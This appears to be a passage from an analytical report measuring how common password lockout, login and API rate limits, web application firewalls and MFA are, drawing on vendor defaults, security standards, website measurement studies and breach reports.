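These figures assume that nobody else uses the account. The employee's own typing mistakes leave the attacker fewer safe guesses, but each successful login resets the count and allows up to nine more. An intruder who already controls an ordinary domain account can normally look up the lockout policy and other accounts' failure counts, and time guesses accordingly.

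The limit applies to each account separately, so password spraying multiplies the total number of guesses. At a company with 5,000 accounts, an attacker could make 4.32 million guesses a day without locking any of them. The attacker may need only one guess per account. If one employee in a thousand uses the same predictable password (an invented rate), trying it once on all 5,000 accounts has a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one account that uses it. Lowering the threshold from ten to five would not prevent this.

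### Counting by account or by address

A system can also count failures by the network address they come from. The two counters catch different attacks:

| Attack | Account counter | Address counter | Both counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many guesses at one account, from one address | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Many guesses at one account, from many addresses | Stops it | Misses it | Stops it |
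| One guess at each of many accounts, from one address | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it |
| One guess at each of many accounts, from many addresses | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Even in the last case, counting failures per address forces the attacker to use more addresses. With a cap of 20 failures an hour, one address can make 480 failed guesses a day, so an attacker would need 9,000 addresses to make 4.32 million a day. To notice such an attack, defenders have to look at total failures across all accounts, which might jump from 50 every 15 minutes to 5,000.

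Some systems instead keep a separate count for each combination of account and address. The account's owner can then still log in from home while the system blocks an attacker elsewhere. But the attacker gets a new set of guesses with every new address, and the system misses spraying even when every guess comes from the same machine.

Counting failed logins by IP address can block legitimate users. People in an office often share one public address, so if 500 of them log in on Monday morning and 4 per cent mistype their password, the office reaches the cap of 20 even without an attack.

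Account counters have a more serious weakness, because anyone who knows a username can lock its owner out. Microsoft warns that an attacker needs only network access to do this and could lock every account in an organization. Locking 5,000 accounts at ten failures each takes 50,000 failed logins, or a little over eight minutes at 100 a second. If the locks last 15 minutes, the attacker can repeat the process when they expire.

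For this reason, Microsoft accepts turning lockout off if an organization both requires complex passwords of at least eight characters and has a reliable way to alert administrators to a series of failed logins. The second condition is hard to meet for a small firm with nobody watching the logs.

Ordinary software can also trigger lockouts. Microsoft notes that an application with an unstable connection may retry a login until it uses up the allowed attempts. The older guide says that administrators often set the threshold too low, at three to five failures, and that users' mistakes and passwords stored by service accounts then cause many lockouts.

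### What Microsoft turns on by default

Microsoft lists the default lockout threshold for a new on-premises Active Directory domain as 0, which means that accounts never lock, however many guesses fail. The older guide gives the same default for Windows NT 4.0, Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, so it has not changed in decades. An administrator has to set the recommended value of ten.

Windows Server 2025 also has no default reset window. According to *Reset account lockout counter after*, a configuration check from the security company Tenable, this is because the window matters only once someone has set a threshold.

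Local accounts, which exist on a single computer, have a newer default. According to a Microsoft support article, computers set up with Windows 11 version 22H2, or with the October 2022 updates already installed, lock an account for ten minutes after ten failed sign-ins within ten minutes. Computers set up earlier and updated afterwards don't get these settings automatically. Microsoft's threshold page still lists 0 as the default for client computers, but the support article is probably the better guide for new machines because it describes this specific change.

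The same update made it possible to lock the built-in local Administrator account, which Windows had exempted so that someone could always log in to fix a problem. The lock applies only to network logins, such as by remote desktop, so an administrator at the machine can still log in.

Joining a company's domain may undo the new default. Microsoft says a domain's lockout threshold applies to both domain accounts and local accounts on member computers. If the domain's threshold is still at its default of 0, a new laptop would presumably lose its limit of ten failed sign-ins when it joins.

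Microsoft has also added a delay to file sharing. TechRadar's *Windows update could help defend against an all-too-common cyberattack* reports that a 2022 test version of Windows 11 waited two seconds after each failed login to a shared folder. The delay doesn't lock anyone out, but an attacker making one guess at a time could still try 43,200 passwords a day, 50 times as many as the recommended lockout settings allow.

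Entra ID has a stricter default than Active Directory. Its "smart lockout" is always on for every customer. According to Microsoft, it locks an account after ten failed sign-ins, or after three in Microsoft's dedicated cloud for US government customers. The first lock lasts one minute. If the next attempt fails, the account locks again, and repeated locks get longer.

Microsoft keeps secret how quickly its account locks lengthen, so that attackers can't plan around it. An attacker who kept guessing would get about 1,450 attempts a day if every lock lasted one minute, but only 20 if each lock lasted twice as long as the one before. Because the locks do lengthen, the real figure for that kind of attack must be below 1,450.

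Smart lockout keeps separate counts for familiar and unfamiliar locations, which reduces the risk that a stranger's guesses will lock out the employee. It also doesn't count repeats of the last three wrong passwords, unless Entra ID passes the password to the company's own servers for checking. Customers need a paid licence to change the threshold or the length of the first lock.

A company that keeps all these default settings therefore has lockout on its cloud accounts but not on its domain accounts. Many companies synchronize passwords between the two, so an intruder on the internal network could make unlimited password guesses against a domain controller, then use the correct password to log in to the company's cloud email, though MFA might still block the login.

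Some companies instead have Entra ID pass each cloud login to the domain for checking. Microsoft advises them to set the domain's lockout threshold at two or three times Entra's, so that Entra blocks an outside attacker before the domain account locks. Entra's default is ten, which would put the domain threshold at 20 to 30. If the domain's counter resets after 15 minutes, someone guessing from inside the network could then make 19 to 29 attempts per window without locking the account, or 1,824 to 2,784 a day.

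We can't tell from the defaults how many domains have no lockout today. Microsoft's remark that administrators often chose a threshold of three to five failed attempts suggests that many had turned lockout on by the early 2000s, but it gives no percentage. An auditor could easily measure the share by sampling domains at random and reading each one's policy, which any ordinary domain user can normally do with one command. Penetration testers also see this setting in their work, but the companies that hire them are probably more careful than average.

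### What the standards require

Four widely used standards limit password guessing, and their limits differ a great deal:

| Standard | Limit |
|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Lock after no more than 10 failures, for at least 30 minutes or until the user proves their identity |
| CIS Benchmark for Windows 11 | Lock after 5 failures or fewer |
| NIST SP 800-63B-4 | Disable the password or other login method after no more than 100 consecutive failures |
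| Cyber Essentials 3.3 | Use at least one of MFA, a limit of 10 guesses in 5 minutes, or a lock after no more than 10 failures |

The account lockout rule in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) covers user accounts on systems within the standard's scope, except accounts on shop terminals that can access only one card number at a time. Assessors have to examine the actual settings.

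The card rule sets a threshold and a duration but no window for counting failures, and Windows permits a window as short as one minute. With that setting, a company could lock accounts for 30 minutes after ten failures and still allow 12,960 guesses a day (9 × 1,440) from an attacker who stops at nine each minute. The rule's two numerical limits allow this, though an assessor might well object because its stated objective is to prevent brute-force password guessing.

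The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, publishes recommended settings for common software. Tenable's *1.2.2 Ensure 'Account lockout threshold' is set* reproduces the CIS lockout threshold for Windows 11. Every Windows domain with the default threshold fails this check. Tenable's *1.2.3 Ensure 'Reset account lockout counter after' is set*, which reproduces an older version of the CIS recommendations, also requires at least 15 minutes before the count of failed logins resets. Together, the two settings allow at most 384 guesses per account per day, less than half as many as Microsoft's recommended values allow.

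NIST, the US standards agency, has the highest threshold on the list, at 100 failed attempts, but its rule is in one respect the strictest because the count resets only when the user logs in successfully. Under Microsoft's recommended settings, an attacker could make 100 guesses in under three hours and continue the next day. A federal agency that has to follow the NIST guideline would therefore need controls beyond those settings.

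NIST chose a limit of 100 guesses to balance the risk of a correct guess against the trouble of restoring access. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so 100 guesses have a one in 10,000 chance of hitting a fixed code. A user who reaches the limit has to register the login method again, which is more trouble than waiting 15 minutes.

*Cyber Essentials* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), doesn't require lockout if a company protects its passwords against guessing in another way, and it lists MFA as sufficient. The scheme always requires MFA for cloud services, so lockout and throttling matter mainly for other logins. A company can therefore be certified without lockout on some or all of its systems, which makes the number of certificates weak evidence of how common lockout is.

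The throttling option is looser than the lockout settings above. A steady ten guesses every five minutes would come to 2,880 a day, but NCSC also wants the wait to grow after each failure, so a system that follows the rule should allow far fewer.

### Limits on website logins

Researchers can test websites for login limits without the owners' help by creating an account and repeatedly entering wrong passwords. Bonneau and Preibusch (2010), in *The password thicket*, did this on 150 sites that offered free accounts. They chose 50 online shops, 50 content sites such as newspapers, and 50 "identity" sites such as webmail services. Some were among the most popular on the web, and others came from a random sample.

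The researchers' script entered one random password a second, using a valid username. If a site allowed 100 guesses, the script then tried the correct password, to check that the site hadn't been silently rejecting everything. It logged in on 126 of the 150 sites (84 per cent), including Amazon, eBay and WordPress. It met no limit on 74 per cent of identity sites, 86 per cent of shops and 92 per cent of content sites.

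Most of the 24 sites with a limit allowed three to six guesses, and Yahoo allowed the most, at 25. Fourteen then required a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software, with each further guess. Five imposed a waiting period and five reset the password. CAPTCHAs were a stronger barrier in 2010 than they are now, because AI models can solve many of them.

The test could have missed some limits, since a site that allowed 500 guesses a day would have looked unprotected. Bonneau and Preibusch thought sites were unlikely to set a limit above 100. They also found that the password-reset pages of 130 sites revealed whether an account existed. An attacker could use this to build a list of valid usernames for password spraying.

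In a 2018 security conference paper, *A Measurement Study of Authentication Rate-Limiting Mechanisms of Modern Websites*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues revisited how popular sites implement lockout and throttling. They were concerned that attackers could now guess passwords more efficiently by using a victim's personal details, old passwords and passwords from other sites. An attacker with that information may need only a few guesses, so a limit that stops someone trying a list of common passwords may still allow too many attempts.

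*Will Any Password Do?* (2018) describes a similar small test, in which researchers entered wrong passwords for their own accounts on 12 services and met CAPTCHAs, temporary blocks and full lockouts. Large services combined many mechanisms, while smaller ones tended to lock the account and involve the user. Twelve services are too few for a useful percentage, but the variety suggests that just counting sites with "lockout" would miss much of what large services do.

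These studies are now mainly of historical interest. A later and much larger study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of Website Login Policies* (Al Roomi and Li, 2023), used software to create test accounts and infer each site's login rules from its responses. In a summary of the work, Al Roomi and Li report that only about 25 to 30 per cent of 18,000 sites limited login attempts.

That is higher than the 16 per cent in 2010, but the two samples are too different to measure a trend. The older sample had a large share of famous sites, while the newer one covers 18,000 sites, many of them obscure. The newer figure may be too low for the web as a whole, because software can create accounts most easily on sites with weak defences against automation, which are probably less likely to limit password guessing.

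Al Roomi and Li also found 273 sites that accepted passwords with certain typing errors, such as the wrong capitalization. These sites accepted three kinds of error on average. An attacker who has a nearly correct version of someone's password can therefore get in without finding the exact one, and a limit of ten guesses can let an attacker test more than ten possible passwords.

Many of these weaknesses may come from the default settings of web software. A Georgia Institute of Technology thesis, *Empirical Measurements of the Security, Privacy, and Usability of Website Password Authentication*, found that poor login policies often matched those defaults. Changing the defaults in one popular package could therefore protect many small sites whose owners have never thought about password guessing, much as smart lockout protects Microsoft's cloud customers.

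The 25 to 30 per cent figure describes websites where the public can create accounts. It doesn't estimate how many organizations limit guesses at their employees' passwords. A retailer's staff might log in through Entra ID, where lockout is always on, while its online shop allows unlimited guesses at customers' passwords. The figure is more relevant to an attacker who wants customers' data than to one who wants access to the retailer's network.

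### Limits on APIs

An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data or actions from another. A phone app typically uses an API to log its user in and fetch messages, and a company's accounting software might use its bank's API to download transactions. Services usually identify the caller by an API key or login token and can set a rate limit for each one.

One common method is the token bucket. Each caller has a bucket that holds up to B tokens and refills at R tokens a second. Every request uses one token, and the service refuses requests when the bucket is empty. A caller who starts with a full bucket can make at most B + R × t requests in t seconds. With a bucket of 100 tokens and a refill rate of ten a second, a caller can make a burst of 100 requests and then 864,000 more over a day.

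A simpler method counts requests in fixed periods, such as each minute on the clock. With a cap of 100 a minute, a caller can send 100 requests in the last second of one minute and 100 in the first second of the next. The service then accepts 200 requests in about two seconds, although neither minute exceeds the cap.

Providers often set rate limits to keep one customer from overloading the service, or to charge more for heavy use. Such limits can be far too high to stop an attacker. If an API allows 1,000 requests an hour and returns 100 customer records per request, someone with a stolen key could download 2.4 million records a day without exceeding the limit.

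A rate limit's effectiveness also depends on what the service counts. Some APIs accept several operations in a single request. If one request can contain 100 login attempts and the service counts only requests, a limit of ten requests allows 1,000 guesses. An organization may also limit attempts on its website's login page but not on the API behind its phone app, where an attacker could guess passwords for the same accounts.

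The website studies tested logins, so their percentages don't measure the share of APIs with rate limits. APIs would be harder to test because many require a key from the provider, limits can vary with the customer's contract, and private APIs often have no public documentation. A tester would have to send requests until the service refused them. The standard refusal is error code 429, "Too Many Requests", but some services respond more slowly instead, which is hard to distinguish from a busy server.

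## Web application firewalls

A web application firewall (WAF) examines what a request contains, while MFA, lockout and rate limits restrict who gets in and how often they can try. Most large companies seem to own a WAF, but many of their websites aren't behind it. In the first half of 2025, the security company CyCognito scanned more than 500,000 internet-facing systems belonging to the world's largest firms. Its *Over 50% of Enterprise External Assets Lack WAF Protection, Including PII Pages* reports that 52 per cent of the cloud systems and 66 per cent of the rest had no WAF. Nobody seems to have measured how many deployed WAFs block attacks instead of only logging them.

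### How a WAF handles a request

Suppose a shop's website displays a product when a browser requests the page /item with the parameter id=42. An attacker replaces 42 with a fragment of SQL, the language that most databases use, asking for customers' passwords. If the site pastes the parameter straight into its own database query, the database will run the attacker's command too. This attack is called SQL injection. A typical rule-based WAF handles the request like this:

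1. It decrypts the request, because it can't inspect encrypted traffic.
2. It splits the request into its address, headers, parameters and body, and undoes any encoding that might disguise the contents.
3. It compares each part with a list of rules. Each rule describes a pattern common in attacks, and each match adds points to the request's score.
4. It compares the total with a threshold.
5. If the score reaches the threshold, a WAF in blocking mode returns an error and the website never receives the request. In log-only mode, the WAF records the match and passes the request on.

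The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), a free set of rules that works with several WAFs, gives a request five points for each critical match, three for each warning and two for each notice. By default, it blocks requests that score five or more, so one critical match is enough, as is a warning plus a notice.

Rules can also match harmless requests. A rule that looks for the words "union", "select" and "from" in that order would catch a common form of SQL injection, but also a message saying that the union will select a delegate from each branch. Spir writes in *Understanding your WAF* that security teams face a tradeoff because strict rules produce false positives and permissive ones let attacks through.

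CRS has four "paranoia levels", and each higher level adds stricter rules. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) tested the lowest level, which is the default, on the free WAF ModSecurity by running a commercial vulnerability scanner against a practice website. ModSecurity missed 109 of the scanner's 901 SQL injection inputs, or 12 per cent. The researchers had little reason to tune ModSecurity, because it was the baseline for their own system, which caught 97 per cent.

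If each attempt had an independent 12 per cent chance of going undetected, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 72 per cent chance of getting at least one past the WAF. Real attempts aren't independent, since a rule that catches one will probably catch similar ones. An input that gets through does harm only if the website behind the WAF is vulnerable to it.

### Where the filter sits

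A WAF can run on the web server or on a separate machine in front of it. *A Holistic Approach to Securing Web Applications* (2010) also describes an out-of-band WAF, which monitors traffic without being in its path. It can raise an alert but can't hold a request back while inspecting it.

*Deployment and HTTP/2*, by the testing company NSS Labs, reports a November 2016 survey of 128 security officers at large North American firms. All the firms already used web application firewalls (WAFs), so the survey doesn't measure how common WAFs were. About 42 per cent had the WAF inline, 31 per cent used a reverse proxy (a server that receives visitors' requests on the website's behalf), 20 per cent used a cloud service and 4 per cent had it out of band.

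To use a cloud WAF, the owner usually changes the website's domain settings so that visitors connect to the provider's servers. The provider inspects each request and forwards it to the origin server, the machine that runs the site. If the origin server accepts connections from anyone, an attacker who finds its address can bypass the WAF. The owner can prevent this by configuring the server to accept connections only from the provider.

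### Owning a WAF, covering every site and blocking

After buying a WAF, an organization still has to connect each website to it separately, which requires knowing that the site exists. *The Integration of Cloudflare WAF* (Blum) describes this process at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory that had connected two websites and planned to add many more. A survey at that point could have counted Fermilab as a WAF user even though most of its sites were not yet connected.

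Large companies have a similar problem. Igal Zeifman, CyCognito's vice president of marketing, said in Security Boulevard's *Massive Number of Internet Exposed Assets Still Lack WAF Protection* (2025) that most organizations have licensed a WAF but don't use it consistently. CyCognito found that companies have an average of 12 different WAF products, and some have more than 30. It blames years of purchases by different teams and regions, which leave nobody responsible for checking that every site is protected.

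Switching a connected site to blocking mode takes more work, because a rule that is harmless on one site may reject customers' orders on another. Vercara (2024), a WAF provider, starts new customers in alert mode with live traffic and then helps them remove false positives. A company that never finishes this tuning may leave the WAF in alert mode.

Some products also separate detection from blocking by design. Cloudflare, which runs a large content delivery network (CDN) and sells security services, says its protection for AI applications always runs detection. The system labels each prompt as malicious or not, and customers can use the labels in their own blocking rules.

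### How outsiders detect a WAF

A scanner can look for a provider's header in a website's reply, and it can also look up who owns the site's network address. W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market shares of reverse proxy services* (2025), for example, relies partly on a database of internet addresses.

Neither clue shows whether the WAF is on. A CDN such as Cloudflare's keeps copies of web pages close to visitors, so the pages load faster, and absorbs floods of unwanted traffic. Many site owners want only those services. Since 2022, Cloudflare has by default applied a small set of rules against widespread, serious vulnerabilities to sites on its free plan, but customers have to pay for its fuller sets and turn them on.

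In an older breakdown from Cloudflare, ready-made WAF rules accounted for 1.5 per cent of the traffic it blocked, customer-written rules for 19 per cent, and protection against floods of requests for 66 per cent. The 1.5 per cent doesn't show how many customers use the ready-made rules, because a single flood can contain millions of requests.

A scanner can check for a web application firewall (WAF) by adding harmless SQL to a request and seeing whether the site returns an error. Zyte, a web-scraping company, sent such requests in October 2025 using the free tool wafw00f. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) explains that the company visited only home pages, once each. A site with a WAF on its login page but not on its home page could therefore appear unprotected.

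Test requests also fail to detect WAFs in log-only mode, because the site responds as if it had no WAF. They can overcount WAFs when the web server or application itself rejects an unusual request.

Some sites also block the scanner before it can measure anything. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular websites with four browser set-ups. A common automated browser was blocked on 15.2 per cent of them, and the other three on about 7 per cent. The researchers attributed 82 per cent of the blocks to bot detection, and found that the rate of blocking depended on which provider carried the site. A scan that drops blocked sites will therefore undercount some providers' customers more than others'.

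Research on bot detection also has difficulty telling detection from blocking. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) warns that a site with a detection script doesn't necessarily block anyone. It cites one earlier study in which 14 per cent of 100,000 front pages detected a particular research browser, and another in which only 2.9 per cent of 10,000 popular sites blocked automated visitors. The two studies used different tools and samples, but the number of sites with detection scripts could clearly be much higher than the number that block visitors.

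### How many websites have one

Published figures range from about a quarter of websites to more than nine in ten, mainly because they count different things:

| Source | What it counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyCognito | Large companies' cloud systems with a WAF | January–June 2025 | 47.7% |
| CyCognito | Large companies' other internet-facing systems with a WAF | January–June 2025 | 33.6% |
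| Zyte | Popular home pages with a sign of a WAF | October 2025 | 92.4% |
| W3Techs | All websites behind Cloudflare | July 2026 | 23.9% |

CyCognito's figures are the most useful for estimating what share of a large company's systems WAFs cover, because it matched each system to its owner. It studied companies from the Forbes Global 2000, excluded parked domains and placeholder pages, and looked for signs of more than 150 WAF technologies. It doesn't say how many systems were in the cloud, so overall coverage could be between 34 and 48 per cent. If the 500,000 systems were spread evenly over 2,000 companies, each would have 250, at least 130 of them without a WAF.

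Coverage was better on cloud pages that collect personal data, such as login and checkout pages, but 39 per cent had no WAF. Outside the cloud, 63 per cent of such pages had none, hardly better than for other systems. CyCognito also examined traffic at a dozen well-known companies and found busy applications without a WAF. CyCognito data scientist Zohar Venturero says in SecurityInfoWatch's *Hidden Gaps in WAF Protection are Creating Inconsistent Enterprise Security* (2025) that the same companies' flagship applications were fully protected.

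CyCognito sells a service that finds unprotected systems, so it benefits from reporting large gaps. Its scan would also count a site as unprotected if the site's WAF left no recognizable trace. But if the scan sometimes mistook a content delivery network for a WAF, the real gaps would be larger than reported. Even if a third of the cloud systems counted as unprotected had a WAF that the scan missed, about 35 per cent of cloud systems would still have none.

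Zyte's *Nine in ten websites run a WAF* reports a much higher share, 92.4 per cent of 11,100 home pages, but this figure is harder to trust. The products it counts as WAFs include Amazon's load balancer, which spreads requests over several servers, and Varnish, which stores copies of pages. Cloudflare, Amazon's delivery network and Amazon's load balancer make up 48.5 per cent of the detections, and Zyte couldn't identify the product in another 31.6 per cent. About four-fifths of the detections are therefore weak evidence that anyone has turned on WAF rules.

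The figure also conflicts with another result from the same scan. Zyte reports that 18.5 per cent of the pages had no detectable barrier, and WAFs are one of the six barriers it looked for, so at most 81.5 per cent of pages could have had one. Zyte sells tools for getting past such barriers, so it has a reason to present them as widespread. The scan also triggered a rate limit on 23.7 per cent of the pages where it detected a WAF, a figure Zyte considers an undercount.

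W3Techs covers a much larger part of the web, but it counts delivery and protection services, not WAFs. On 30 December 2025, 20.9 per cent of all websites used Cloudflare, 1.6 per cent used Amazon's CloudFront, and 74.5 per cent used none of the services that W3Techs monitors. By 16 July 2026, Cloudflare's share had risen to 23.9 per cent, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026). Some of the sites that use none of these services run a WAF on their own server, which W3Techs wouldn't count.

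### Differences by size and sector

Popular websites are more likely to use Cloudflare. WhatCMS's *Cloudflare* reports, in an undated count, that 49 per cent of the top thousand sites use it, compared with 31 per cent of the top million and 19 per cent of all sites. W3Techs gives 60.5 per cent for the top thousand, but that is a share of only the sites with a known proxy service.

Popularity is only a rough guide to company size, and there is little good data on WAFs at small firms. In *NGINX survey*, Wallarm, which sells web security products, describes an old survey by the makers of the NGINX web server. In that survey, 57 per cent of organizations used a WAF, as did as many as 69 per cent of smaller companies. The respondents were technology professionals, so the smaller companies probably included many software firms and few businesses such as cafés. A small firm may also have a WAF without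 knowing it if a website-building service runs its site.

Zyte's figures by industry are probably too high, like its overall figure, but they suggest some differences:

| Sector | Popular home pages with a sign of a WAF |
|---|---|
| Education | 98% |
| Insurance | 86% |
| Public utilities | 83% |
| Government | 80% |
| Military | 77% |
| Airlines | 76% |

Zyte attributes the low figures for airlines and the military to specialist hosting that predates cloud WAFs. These organizations may also use WAFs on their own premises, which a scan is less likely to recognize. The data include about 100 sites per industry, so a ten-point difference, such as the one between airlines and insurers, could be due to chance even in a random sample.

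*An Empirical Infrastructure-Level Assessment of Web Application Firewall Deployments* (Parmaksız, 2026) examined 204 Turkish university websites with several detection tools. Cloud WAFs were the most common kind, especially Cloudflare's. The study also found significant weaknesses due to misconfiguration or unchanged default settings, so education's high score doesn't show that universities have configured their WAFs well.

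### Blocking or only logging

The most detailed survey on log-only mode is more than five years old. Grady and DeMattia (2021), in *Reaching the Tipping Point of Web Application and API Security*, asked 500 organizations what they had done in the past year because of false positives from their web and API security tools:

| Action | Share of organizations |
|---|---|
| Switched tools to log or monitor mode | 53% |
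| Turned tools off | 12% |
| Both | 26% |
| Neither | 9% |

Of the organizations surveyed, 79 per cent had switched at least one tool to logging and 38 per cent had turned at least one off. But the average organization had 11 such tools, including WAFs, bot filters and API protection. If each of 11 tools had an independent 13 per cent chance of being switched to logging, 78 per cent of organizations would have switched at least one (1 − 0.87¹¹). The survey results are therefore consistent with most tools being in blocking mode.

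False positives were disruptive enough to explain why organizations made these changes. Respondents estimated that 45 per cent of alerts were false, and 46 per cent reported that false positives had taken applications offline for an average of at least a few days. Fastly, which sells web security products, commissioned the survey, and the paper argues that customers should replace older tools with newer, unified ones. Three-quarters of the organizations had at least 1,000 employees, so the survey provides little evidence about small firms.

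An older Ponemon Institute survey asked specifically about WAFs and covered 595 US organizations, according to Information Security Buzz's *Ineffective protection, time-consuming management, high cost of ownership all play a role*. Data Center Knowledge reports that 43 per cent of organizations relied on WAFs to generate alerts, 35 per cent for detection and blocking, and 22 per cent for both. These shares add up to 100, so the first group probably used WAFs only for alerts and the other 57 per cent did at least some blocking. Cequence Security, which released the survey, sells other ways to protect web applications and so benefits if people are dissatisfied with WAFs.

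Both surveys suggest that WAFs were often run in log-only mode, but neither gives the share of websites where a WAF would stop an attack today. Researchers could estimate that share by sending test requests to a random sample of each company's sites and counting only clear refusals, though a refusal would show only that the WAF blocks that kind of request.

### The card industry's requirement

Since 31 March 2025, PCI DSS rule 6.4.2, quoted in netnea's *WAF Operations for PCI Companies*, has required organizations to have an automated technical solution in front of public-facing web applications within the standard's scope. The solution must continually detect and prevent web-based attacks. It must be running, up to date and generating audit logs, and it must "either block web-based attacks or generate an alert that is immediately investigated".

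A WAF in log-only mode can therefore satisfy the rule if it sends alerts and someone investigates them immediately. A small web shop would need someone available around the clock to do this, so blocking is likely to be cheaper, even with some false positives.

Before that date, organizations could have the application reviewed instead of installing an automated solution. The older rule, which WithPCI reproduces, required them to do this at least once a year and after significant changes, and to correct the weaknesses found. Pappalexis, Whetstone and colleagues (2017) described essentially the same choice in an NSS Labs brief on WAF use in US companies. A company that had relied on reviews now needs an automated solution as well.

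The standard covers merchants, payment processors, banks that issue cards, banks that handle payments for merchants, and their service providers, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*. It doesn't cover every website these organizations own, so a retailer could protect its checkout with a WAF and leave its recruitment site without one. A small shop that sends customers to a payment company's page to enter their card details can generally use a shorter self-assessment that omits rule 6.4.2.

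A company can avoid licence fees by building a WAF from free software. OWASP CRS's *How CRS contributes to PCI DSS compliance* (2025) presents the CRS rules as suited to the PCI DSS requirement. Someone still has to install the WAF, tune it and respond to its alerts.

It is too early to tell how much the requirement has increased WAF use. CyCognito collected its data from January to June 2025, so its results include systems found both before and after the deadline. It also counts contact forms and ordinary logins, as well as checkouts, as pages that collect personal data, so the 39 per cent of cloud pages without a WAF doesn't measure how many companies break the card rule.

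## What breach and insurance data say about missing controls

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 incidents that the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. MFA was off or not fully configured in 59 per cent of them. As with other incident records, this share probably overstates how common such gaps are among all organizations.

### What counts as lacking MFA

Sophos found that the 59 per cent included victims who believed MFA was on when it wasn't, victims who had turned it on but misconfigured it, and victims who knew they didn't have it. Some in the last group lacked it because managers were "uncomfortable" with the concept. Sophos doesn't give the size of each group, so the share of victims with no MFA at all could be well below 59 per cent.

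Companies that use MFA every day can fall into the second group. At one company, employees entered their passwords on a fake login page and then approved the MFA prompts. Nearly a week later the attacker was still using a stolen session, because the company rarely required users to repeat MFA. Sophos blames the company's weak MFA configuration, so this incident probably counts towards the 59 per cent.

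Missing logs, the second most common problem, could make the figure too low. If investigators couldn't tell how a victim had set up MFA, the incident presumably still counts among the 661 but not among the 393.

A victim can also lack MFA but be attacked in a way that doesn't require logging in. Sophos traces 67.3 per cent of incidents to compromised identities, which include stolen or guessed passwords and stolen session tokens. Between 26.8 per cent (67.3 + 59.5 − 100) and 59.5 per cent of incidents involved both a compromised identity and an MFA gap. The share of break-ins that better MFA might have prevented is therefore very uncertain, even within this dataset.

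Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, uses a broader category in its quarterly reviews. *IR trends Q4 2025* groups misconfigured, absent and bypassed MFA together as "MFA issues". *IR trends Q1 2026* found weaknesses of this kind in 35 per cent of cases. *IR trends Q2 2026* put "authentication abuse" at 65 per cent. Its examples are mostly of attackers getting around MFA, such as by stealing session tokens or sending prompts until an employee approves one, so many of these victims must have had MFA in place.

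| Source | Incidents | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | 661 | MFA off or not fully configured | 59% |
| Cisco Talos, first quarter of 2026 | Possibly 17 | MFA missing, partly enabled or bypassed | 35% |
| Cisco Talos, second quarter of 2026 | No total given | "Authentication abuse", largely MFA bypass | 65% |

The total of 17 cases is inferred, because Cisco Talos doesn't give one for the first quarter. Several of its percentages (18, 24 and 35) match three, four and six cases out of 17, and no technique in its table appears more than five times. If there were 17 cases, each one moved the MFA figure by about six points. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error from about 17 to 59 per cent, so the jump to 65 per cent could be partly chance.

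*IR trends Q3 2026* (Johnson, 2026) again lists the lack of strong MFA among the most frequent weaknesses. Its examples include spying campaigns against telecommunications companies, where investigators found password-only logins and no evidence of MFA.

### Why victims aren't a sample of organizations

Suppose that 60 per cent of victims lack MFA but only 30 per cent of all organizations do (the second figure is invented). The odds that a victim lacks MFA are 0.6 to 0.4, and the odds for organizations in general are 0.3 to 0.7. The odds ratio is:

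(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ÷ (0.3 ÷ 0.7) = 3.5

Of 10,000 organizations, 3,000 would have no MFA and 7,000 would have it. If attackers broke into 100 of them in a year, 60 of the victims would be organizations without MFA and 40 would be organizations with it. The risk of a break-in would then be 2 per cent without MFA and 0.57 per cent with it, or 3.5 times as high without it. The 60 per cent figure therefore reflects both the extra risk of going without MFA and how many organizations do so.

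Many populations could produce the same 60 per cent:

| Risk without MFA, compared with having it | Share of all organizations without MFA |
|---|---|
| The same | 60% |
| 2 times as high | 43% |
| 3.5 times as high | 30% |
| 10 times as high | 13% |

We can't determine from incident data which row is right, because the available surveys don't supply a population figure that uses the same definition of lacking MFA. In the British survey, 53 per cent of businesses didn't report any MFA. Combining that with the Sophos figure gives an odds ratio of only 1.3, which is nearly worthless as an estimate of how much MFA helps. Sophos might count a firm as not fully configured when the survey counts it as having MFA, and the survey's figure mostly describes micro businesses.

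Even a sound ratio wouldn't show that MFA accounts for the whole difference. Firms without MFA often lack other precautions too, as the Dutch figures for very small firms suggest, and turning on MFA wouldn't add the others.

These statistics also depend on who hires the investigators, and pricing can affect them too. About 69 per cent of the Sophos incidents came from customers who pay the company to monitor their networks, and who may notice intrusions that other firms would miss. Organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees supplied 84 per cent of the data, and manufacturers were the largest sector at 20 per cent. Email account break-ins rose fourfold in a year. Sophos suspects this was because it had begun to sell investigations by the hour, which made smaller incidents worth investigating.

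### How attackers got in

Several reports count how attackers got in instead of which controls were missing. The largest is Verizon's annual breach report, whose 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break (2026). Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31 per cent of breaches, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Credential abuse fell to 13 per cent, partly because Verizon changed its categories. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) presents the breadth of its data as its advantage over single-vendor reports. Combining many sources does reduce the influence of any one company's customers, but the data still covers only victims.

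Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that only 23 per cent of the suppliers and other third parties in Verizon's data fully fixed their MFA issues. This is a rate of repair, so it doesn't show how many had such issues.

*M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report by Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Its percentages for industries and detection times are consistent with a total of 412 investigations, 54 of them involving ransomware. In cases where Mandiant could identify how the attackers got in, 9 per cent began with stolen credentials, down from 16 per cent in 2024, and 11 per cent began with voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones someone at the company. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes groups that target IT help desks to get around MFA, which again implies that the victims had it.

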